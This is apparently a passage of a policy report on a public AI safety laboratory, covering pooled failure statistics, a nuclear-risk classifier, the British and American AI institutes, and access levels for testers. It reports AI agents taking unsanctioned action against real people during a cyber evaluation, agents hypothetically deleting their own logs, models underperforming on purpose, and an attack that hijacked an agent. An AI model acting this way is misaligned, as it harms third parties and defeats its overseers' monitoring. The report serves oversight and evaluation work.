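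A laboratory would add much more before release, when outsiders cannot buy access and a developer can still change its plans. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time it and Anthropic published their findings. Governments also cannot count on companies to repeat the exercise for every new model. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. They thought publishing test materials for everybody would be easier. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but wanted more standardised software and said the American and British institutes were particularly valuable for this.

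Publishing a test lets many more people use it, but TBI worries that developers will then train on the questions. A laboratory could publish the software and some sample questions and keep the other questions private for its own comparisons. Two companies testing each other could not easily do this, because each would see the other's questions as soon as its model had to answer them.

### Pooling records of rare failures

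Some failures are so rare that one developer may never see them in testing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its AI agent ever deletes the logs that record its actions, and it sees no failure in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

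(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 10,000 runs the bound is about 3 in 10,000. An agent that failed at this rate and carried out a million tasks a day would delete its logs 300 times a day.

If five developers each have 10,000 runs without a failure, they can pool the runs without doing any more testing. The same formula with 50,000 runs gives a bound of about 0.6 in 10,000, a fifth of the bound each developer has alone. This assumes that all five models fail at the same rate.

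If the rates differ, the pooled record gives a much weaker bound on any one model's failure rate. Suppose the five rates add up to *S*. The chance that all five developers see no failures in 10,000 runs each is about *e* to the power of −10,000*S*, so it depends only on the sum. The 95 percent bound on *S* is 3 in 10,000, which makes the bound on the average rate 0.6 in 10,000. But one model could have a rate of 3 in 10,000 while the other four never fail. For a hospital that uses only one of these models, the pooled record therefore gives no tighter bound than that model's own 10,000 runs.

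This could mislead people. Suppose that four models never delete their logs and the fifth does so 2 times in 10,000. There is about a 14 percent chance that all 50,000 runs will pass without a failure. If that happens and the fifth developer relies on the pooled bound, it will expect no more than 60 failures in a million tasks but get about 200.

The problem is worse when developers contribute different numbers of runs. If one supplies 46,000 and the other four supply 1,000 each, the pooled bound is still 0.6 in 10,000. But 1,000 runs without a failure can show only that a model's failure rate is below about 30 in 10,000, so a developer that had done very little testing could take credit for a rival's work.

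A record with no failures does not show whether the rates are equal, since equal and unequal rates can both produce it. The laboratory would need other evidence. In the study with 300,000 scenarios, models from the four companies responded very differently to many of the same scenarios, and so did models from the same company. The study did not measure rare failures, so it does not prove that their rates differ, but it is a reason not to assume the rates are equal. The laboratory could also compare milder and more common faults. If one model often tries to edit its logs and the others never do, it would be unwise to pool the models' records on deleting logs.

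Pooling is much better for finding failures than for showing that there are none. The chance that at least one developer sees a failure depends on the sum of their models' failure rates, whether or not those rates are equal. Suppose the average rate is 1 in 20,000. A developer whose model has this rate has only a 39 percent chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 runs, but five developers doing 10,000 runs each have a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will see one. Once one developer sees the failure, the laboratory can write a test that provokes it and send the test to the other four.

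For this to work, developers would have to report how many runs they did and what went wrong. They would also have to record the model version, the task, the safeguards in use and how each failure was detected. If their monitoring misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for 10,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound could be close to 3 percent.

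Companies already share some information about failures. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards.

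The narrow scope probably helps, because it puts the people who fix these problems in touch with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It says the first year brought concrete improvements at member companies.

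But the Forum has not published figures that would let an outsider judge this claim, such as how many weaknesses members reported or how many they fixed. Felstead noted in 2025 that the public knew little about how the sharing worked. Members also decide what to report. Sharing a jailbreak can help a company fix a weakness, but it does not show how often models fail, because members do not have to report how many attempts the jailbreak took.

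New laws could help complete the record. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to state whether an incident involved a model used only inside the company. Those reports would cover serious failures at companies that might not volunteer them. However, a law limited to critical incidents would leave out most near-misses and might not reveal how many runs took place without trouble.

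The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing works better than compulsory reporting for near-misses, and warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or reporting duties. The Forum represents the companies, but the incentive it describes is real. A laboratory could collect near-misses separately from the regulator's incident reports, much as aviation authorities pool safety data, if the law protected contributors and antitrust rules allowed the exchange. It could then publish industry totals and keep individual records confidential. There would be enough near-misses to collect, given the number of agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in 2026.

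### Building filters with classified knowledge

To stop its model from helping somebody build a nuclear weapon, a company needs staff who know which details would help a weapon designer, but governments classify many of those details. Six of the world's richest technology companies could not solve this problem by pooling their knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts at its workshops said it was hard to make progress on the risks without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum therefore concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian facilities.

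Anthropic got around this obstacle by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in April 2024. They tested it in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

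After about a year of this testing, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a conversation about making weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's security classification allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they turned it into a working classifier. Because Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations and the NNSA could not reveal all its secrets, Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the process.

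In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. The percentages imply that roughly 73 percent of them were harmful, so if there were about 300, only about 80 were harmless.

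The formula for rare failures also applies to false alarms. If the classifier raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the 95 percent upper bound on its false alarm rate is nearly 4 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would cause difficulties. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A classifier with that rate would still have a 45 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts.

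The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East, it flagged users who were only discussing current events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes by adding a step that summarises several flagged conversations together to give more context. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were entering harmful prompts as part of their routine work and did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real conversations, and nobody knows how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

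Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. There is little sign that they have. In its January 2026 paper on nuclear security, the Forum mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but does not report that any other member has adopted Anthropic's. Another company may have done so privately. Any company using the classifier would have to adapt it to its own systems, and probably arrange its own checks with the NNSA.

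A laboratory whose staff hold security clearances could make it easier for developers to adopt filters. If five developers each had to work with three agencies, on nuclear, biological and cyber risks, they would need 15 separate arrangements. If the developers and agencies each worked with the laboratory instead, eight would be enough. The laboratory could give every developer the same list of warning signs and keep a secret set of test prompts to check each developer's filter. Developers could still build different filters, which would make it less likely that one prompt got past all of them, although a gap in the shared list could affect everyone.

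Dealing with one company at a time also leaves the work vulnerable to a dispute with that company. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department later stopped using Anthropic's products entirely. The NNSA belongs to a different department, so the dispute need not affect the classifier. But if a similar dispute did end such a partnership, other developers could make little use of the knowledge that went into the classifier unless somebody else held it. A laboratory could keep supplying the other developers even if the government ordered it to stop working with one company.

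The nuclear classifier is better evidence of the value of government expertise than of the need for a new institution. The NNSA and Anthropic built it without a public AI laboratory, and a small liaison office might be enough to help a second company copy it. The case for a laboratory would be stronger if several developers wanted filters on several subjects and governments had to keep updating them as models changed.

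### Paying for long-term research and giving away the results

Claims that no company will pay for a project are hard to check, because a developer may turn down a project either because rivals would get most of the benefit or because the project is bad. Ho and colleagues propose a sensible standard, that public research on AI safety should speed up progress or extend the reach of its results. Funding work that a company would have done anyway may do neither.

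Companies pay for some research and share it. Anthropic has been releasing materials for several of the tests it used on OpenAI's models, and the Frontier Model Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on testing models for harmful intentions takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. Companies have also become less open about how they build models. Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, but companies now disclose very little of this kind.

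A good candidate for public money is a study of whether safety tests predict what models do after release. Bowman and colleagues say they are unsure how many real problems their tests miss, and how many of the problems the tests find would matter outside an artificial scenario. A laboratory could give a fixed set of tests to every major model at release, record the scores, and follow each model for two years. Researchers would then compare the scores with the incidents that had occurred, allowing for how widely people had used each model and for what purposes. If models that did badly on a sabotage test were no more likely than the others to cause incidents, developers and regulators should stop relying on that test.

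No developer has much reason to pay for such a study. It would take longer than the commercial life of many models, and it needs data from several companies because one developer releases too few models to show a pattern. Its results would help every rival equally, and might show that a test the company had advertised was worthless. The laboratory would need access to old models after their developers had withdrawn them, so its agreements should guarantee this from the start.

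Research on making AI agents more reliable is harder to judge. Customers pay for reliable agents, so developers already have good reason to fund most of it. A laboratory might still support a method that would take many years to develop or would work only if every company adopted it. Its managers could ask developers in confidence which projects they had considered and rejected, and why. Some companies would name projects only to get a public subsidy. The laboratory could commit to giving all developers the results at the same time, so that a company seeking a private advantage would have less reason to recommend a project.

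The laboratory can give its results away without publishing everything. A paper on how safeguards fail may also help people break them, and the Forum plans to share with other companies some tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. For work like this, the laboratory could publish its methods and overall findings and give the working attacks only to developers that agree to protect them. Independent scientists could not then repeat the experiments in full, so the laboratory should let a few of them examine the restricted material.

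## Learning from the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States have each run something close to a public AI safety laboratory since they announced their institutes in November 2023. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on companies' goodwill. They have tested several models together. But after three years, the British institute, UK AISI, has about eight times the annual funding of its American counterpart, CAISI. UK AISI also still publishes its findings, while CAISI has stopped reporting on the models it tests.

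### UK AISI's money, staff and agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British technology department, according to its website, so it answers to ministers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, mainly on subjects that matter to national security and public safety.

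The British institute's budget is about £66 million a year, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026. The column also reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which is probably meant for several years, since it would cover more than three and a half at that rate. These are press figures, not official accounts, but they fit the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget.

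In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not say over what period it would be spent. The money would raise the institute's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over five.

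The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This may be harmless, because the lab's job is to watch for diseases. But if UK AISI came to rely on such credits, it would depend on the companies whose models it tests.

Industry has supported more public spending on both institutes. techUK, a trade body for British technology companies, had asked for the increase in UK AISI's funding (*Budget Bytes*, 2026), and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money. Companies may find the institutes useful, but they may also prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator.

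UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Mint reports that they came from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many took a pay cut. A public laboratory can evidently recruit people with experience at frontier companies without matching those companies' salaries. Ho and colleagues worry that such a laboratory could draw staff away from the companies' safety teams. Whether UK AISI has done so is unclear, because we don't know how many of its recruits had been doing safety work for the developers.

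Staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the column, they talk privately about their concerns over new AI systems, and many want more government intervention. Companies would probably share less without such agreements, but the agreements also mean that the public hears about these concerns only if the institute decides to publish them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through voluntary arrangements. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with AISI. A research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications, according to AISI. One research topic is whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

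These relationships have given the institute access it could not have bought. For example, it got early access to Anthropic's Mythos while Anthropic was restricting the model because of its cyber capabilities. But early access does not necessarily include the weights, which some research requires, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the results.

UK AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and in April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on "systemic safety". Grants let a laboratory draw on researchers who don't want to leave their universities.

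### What UK AISI learned by testing rival models

In May 2026, UK AISI reported on tests in which AI agents attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

A long simulation measures whether an agent can keep going without a fatal mistake, which short, separate questions cannot do. Suppose an agent must complete 32 steps, has the same chance *q* of getting through each one, and cannot retry. Its chance of finishing is *q*³². To finish 30 percent of the time, it needs a *q* of about 96.3 percent, and to finish 60 percent of the time, about 98.4 percent. Real agents can often retry, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small gain in reliability at each step, which a developer might hardly notice in short tests, can double the chance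 that the whole attack succeeds.

The result is useful mainly because it shows that models from two competing developers could both complete the whole attack. A government planning its defences needs to know this, because restricting one company's model would not remove the danger. The result does not establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. If both models had a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. An outsider could not have made this comparison by paying for ordinary access to Mythos Preview.

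The institute has also measured how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail closed models at cyber tasks. It compared each open model's release date with those of closed models that had performed about as well. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched frontier closed models that had come out four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

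The two ranges overlap, so the gap may have narrowed only slightly. Even so, governments and developers can use the estimate to judge roughly how much time they have. A company can put safeguards around a closed model, but within months somebody may publish the weights of a model with similar cyber capabilities, and users can remove that model's safeguards.

CAISSI, then called CAISI, reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

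To compare overall capabilities, CAISI combined its tests into one scale. According to NIST (2026), a rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1. A model 200 points higher would solve about 76 percent of them, and one 400 points higher would solve about 91 percent. The scale allows models from rival companies and different years to appear on the same chart, although their positions depend on which tasks the institute chose.

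The two institutes' agreement about GLM-5.2 is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators, because the institutes often work together and may share assumptions or methods. In July 2026 they jointly examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Before that date, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave governments an early assessment of a model that anyone would soon be able to download. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. A laboratory that can produce even a preliminary answer within days is much more useful to a government than one that needs six months.

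UK AISI's published work goes beyond cyber attacks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods the institute has developed for alignment evaluation. The institute's large study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science*, where outside scientists could examine it. The institute has also released optstop, a free tool that developers can use to save computing power by stopping a test once its estimate is precise enough. But the institute has not always published quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in its results, came after two years of testing.

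Testing can itself do harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the institute changed its testing procedures afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute deserves credit for reporting its failure, since other evaluators can learn from it. A laboratory that tests the most capable agents of several developers concentrates their risks in one place, so its designers should budget for containment as a basic expense, like salaries and computing power.

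### CAISSI's mandate, agreements and results

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In December 2024 it and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 the Trump administration gave it its current name and a more commercial purpose. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

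NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate. CAISSI is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors, or hidden malicious behaviour, in foreign ones. Internationally, its job is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help ensure that the United States dominates AI standards.

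These jobs conflict because an institute that promotes American AI abroad has a reason to judge American models leniently, and foreign governments may suspect it of doing so even when it doesn't. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed AI adoption throughout the American economy first among the centre's areas of focus. A public laboratory would be more convincing if another agency handled promotion.

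CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and targeted research. They build on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The companies therefore remained willing to cooperate after the change of administration, but under different terms.

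The centre also has some influence over government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate AI products that the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, is considering buying. This is a weaker version of TBI's idea that governments should refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel has not evaluated.

The best evidence that CAISSI can help a developer comes from OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that the company's work with NIST yielded insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its systems. OpenAI's engineers had at first dismissed the vulnerabilities as useless to an attacker because of existing safeguards. Outside researchers then established that a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computers an AI agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites.

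The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations in which experts from both institutes look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help to fix them. Private security firms can also find such weaknesses, so the OpenAI case supports outside testing in general more strongly than it supports a public laboratory.

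DualChem, a test released in the autumn of 2026, is a better argument for a public body. CAISSI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, under a research agreement they announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions, which are harder for a model to judge because the answers could serve good or bad purposes.

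Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. With 600 questions, chance can move a score by about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap between a typical model and the best. But a high score does not prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. To find that out, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

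The results on safeguards are more useful to developers. Models often differed from experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that the answer might be misused. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found that they did not. If this holds across companies, developers may be making similar mistakes in how they teach models to refuse. A developer that tests only its own models could miss that the problem is shared.

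DualChem also suggests how a small institute can do more with its budget. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied experience in building tests. The questions stay private. But the first test took more than a year and a half to appear, which is slow given how quickly models change. The arrangement also gives a contractor considerable influence over what the government measures, particularly if the institute has too few experts to check the contractor's work.

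### CAISSI's silence and the White House framework

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Public reports on models stopped in the summer. NIST released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the same month. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November, CAISI's web page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

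Even before the halt, CAISI published more about some countries' models than about others. Its public assessments in 2026 included those of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Publishing such work makes practical sense because independent scientists can download open weights and check the results. An American developer that shares an unreleased model will usually want the findings kept confidential. But a buyer comparing American and Chinese products needs both sets of results, and a centre with a mandate to promote American technology is poorly placed to publish only one set.

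CAISSI still produces other work. In October it published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. They cover incidents in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant action that breaks its operator's rules or controls.

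According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give an agent access only to what its task requires, monitor its connections to the outside world, and have independent auditors assess their controls. After an incident, they should confirm that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. This advice would apply equally to a public laboratory, as UK AISI's incident in August illustrates.

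Meanwhile, the White House has given other agencies a central role in testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyber attacks. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the framework on time and was discussing next steps.

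The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. A small group of national security officials develops a classified test and a threshold of cyber capability. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the most advanced models early. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it.

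The White House had not published the framework by September. In October the Federation still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no explicit criteria for trusted partners. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which affect which companies get powerful tools first.

The Federation also objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A government agency pays for each center, and an outside organisation runs it under a long-term contract. FFRDCs have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

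This would probably improve the technical quality of the tests. It would do less to make them independent of the government, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that hopes to renew its contract may hesitate to embarrass its sponsor. It would help if a civilian agency or a close ally could repeat some of the tests.

In June 2026 the government also restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to citizens, and the company suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It is unclear whether tests by CAISI contributed to the decision. If they did, developers have reason to fear that a voluntary test can lead to a ban; otherwise, the government made a major decision about AI safety without its own testing centre. Publishing its reasons for the restriction would have helped developers judge the risk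 of cooperating.

### Whether closeness to the centre of government helps

Critics worry that the informal reporting to the White House, which two former officials described to the Associated Press, could let officials there alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The Associated Press did not report a case of this happening. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to the administration's wider tendency to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

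Others think closeness to the president could make CAISSI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is a reasonable hope for an institute with $10 million a year and no permanent director. A good test result achieves little unless someone with power reads it, and President Trump has taken more interest in the subject since the summer's incidents. His new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, could give CAISSI a way to show him evidence.

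The British institute has also moved closer to the head of government. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The £120 million followed a month later. This timing is consistent with closeness bringing money, but alarm about AI incidents may well have caused both the move and the funding.

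In late November UK AISI sent a briefing letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who asked the institute to publish it. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said it was highly uncertain whether AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them.

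The British arrangement is better because it is more open. Leung's appointment is public, and anybody can compare the letter with what Burnham says about it. In Washington, the public knows about the reporting line only because former officials spoke anonymously.

However, the British arrangement has risks of its own. Burnham is using the letter to support his campaign for an international agreement, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. UK AISI's warnings happen to suit the prime minister's policy, but its independence will be harder to maintain when it reaches a conclusion that the government dislikes, for instance that an expensive public project relies on an unsafe model. A designer should settle beforehand, preferably in law, who may delay a report and for how long.

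### How far two cases can guide a designer

UK AISI is in a stronger position than CAISI, but neither legal power nor a change of governing party explains why. Both institutes lack legal power over developers, and both countries changed governing party, with Labour replacing the Conservatives in July 2024 and Donald Trump succeeding Joe Biden in January 2025. Both new governments renamed their institutes within months, but the British government gave its institute more money.

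CAISSI's small budget is a more obvious explanation, but it did not prevent good technical work. The centre helped correct OpenAI's misjudgement, assessed GLM-5.2 much as UK AISI did, and produced DualChem. More money would presumably have let it do such work more often, but it would not by itself have kept a director in post or the reports public. Planners of a new laboratory should therefore give as much attention to appointments and publication as to the size of the grant.

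Two cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The British institute has had more money, a larger research programme and a government that wants to lead the world on AI safety, all at once. Giving CAISSI a British-sized budget would show more about the effect of money, but only if its mandate and leadership stayed the same.

Neither institute's record establishes how much safer models have become. Developers might have found some of the same flaws later, and outsiders cannot see how many findings the developers ignored. Both institutes could make this easier to judge by publishing, perhaps after a year's delay, how many serious weaknesses they reported to developers, how many the developers fixed, and how long the fixes took. The totals need not identify any company or reveal how an attack worked.

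Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing has if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. The companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. A public institute that relies on voluntary agreements faces nearly the same problem, but a company cannot cut the institute's budget or replace it with a more agreeable rival. The institute can also publish comparisons that no single client would commission, provided its government allows it to.

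The two institutes offer far fewer lessons about the other work that would justify a public laboratory, such as pooling records of rare failures. The American guidance of October 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give CAISSI and the NSA information about near-misses. If they do, this could become the first government collection of such records from competing frontier companies. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether it works unless CAISSI starts publishing again.

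## Obtaining access to the developers' models

The British and American institutes study unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so each developer decides how much they see. Access can range from using the same chat window as customers to working alongside the engineers who trained the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into ways of examining the model, information about it, and time. Plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Some hidden faults are very hard to find by questioning a model, even for a tester who has read all its training data, and a tester with one week will not have time to read a large file of internal reports.

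### What each level of access permits

A laboratory can use a model's public interface, which is open to anyone with an account, to compare products already on sale and measure how they behave with their safeguards on. But a filter may block an answer the model could give, and usage limits may stop a tester from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. The developer reveals little that a customer could not learn. The laboratory takes a greater risk, because its questions reach the developer's servers in readable form and the developer could later train on them.

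At the next level, the developer opens the interface to testers before release, switches off the filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. It also lets testers read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such access for GPT-5. Cyber and biology testers tried versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations read the raw reasoning. This access would also help an attacker get dangerous answers and learn which tricks defeat the filters.

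METR is the outside organization that has had the widest access of this kind. In a pilot that began in February 2026, four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Early access can help even when the serious testing comes after release. The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to learn how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, was built. CAISI later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half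 the time.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and it imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. Charnock and colleagues class it as "grey-box" access, together with log-probabilities, which record how likely the model thinks each possible next word is. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

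Log-probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous six-word reply once in a million attempts. A tester would need about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the reply's probability directly. If the model gives each word a 10 percent chance after the words before it, the chance of the whole reply is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the tester still has to think of other dangerous replies. A skilled tester can also use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which developers keep secret.

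Few outsiders can afford large-scale fine-tuning. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the necessary equipment and skill. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) records that METR made 17 recommendations. Such a review is cheap and can improve a company's experiments, but the reviewer depends on the company to run them.

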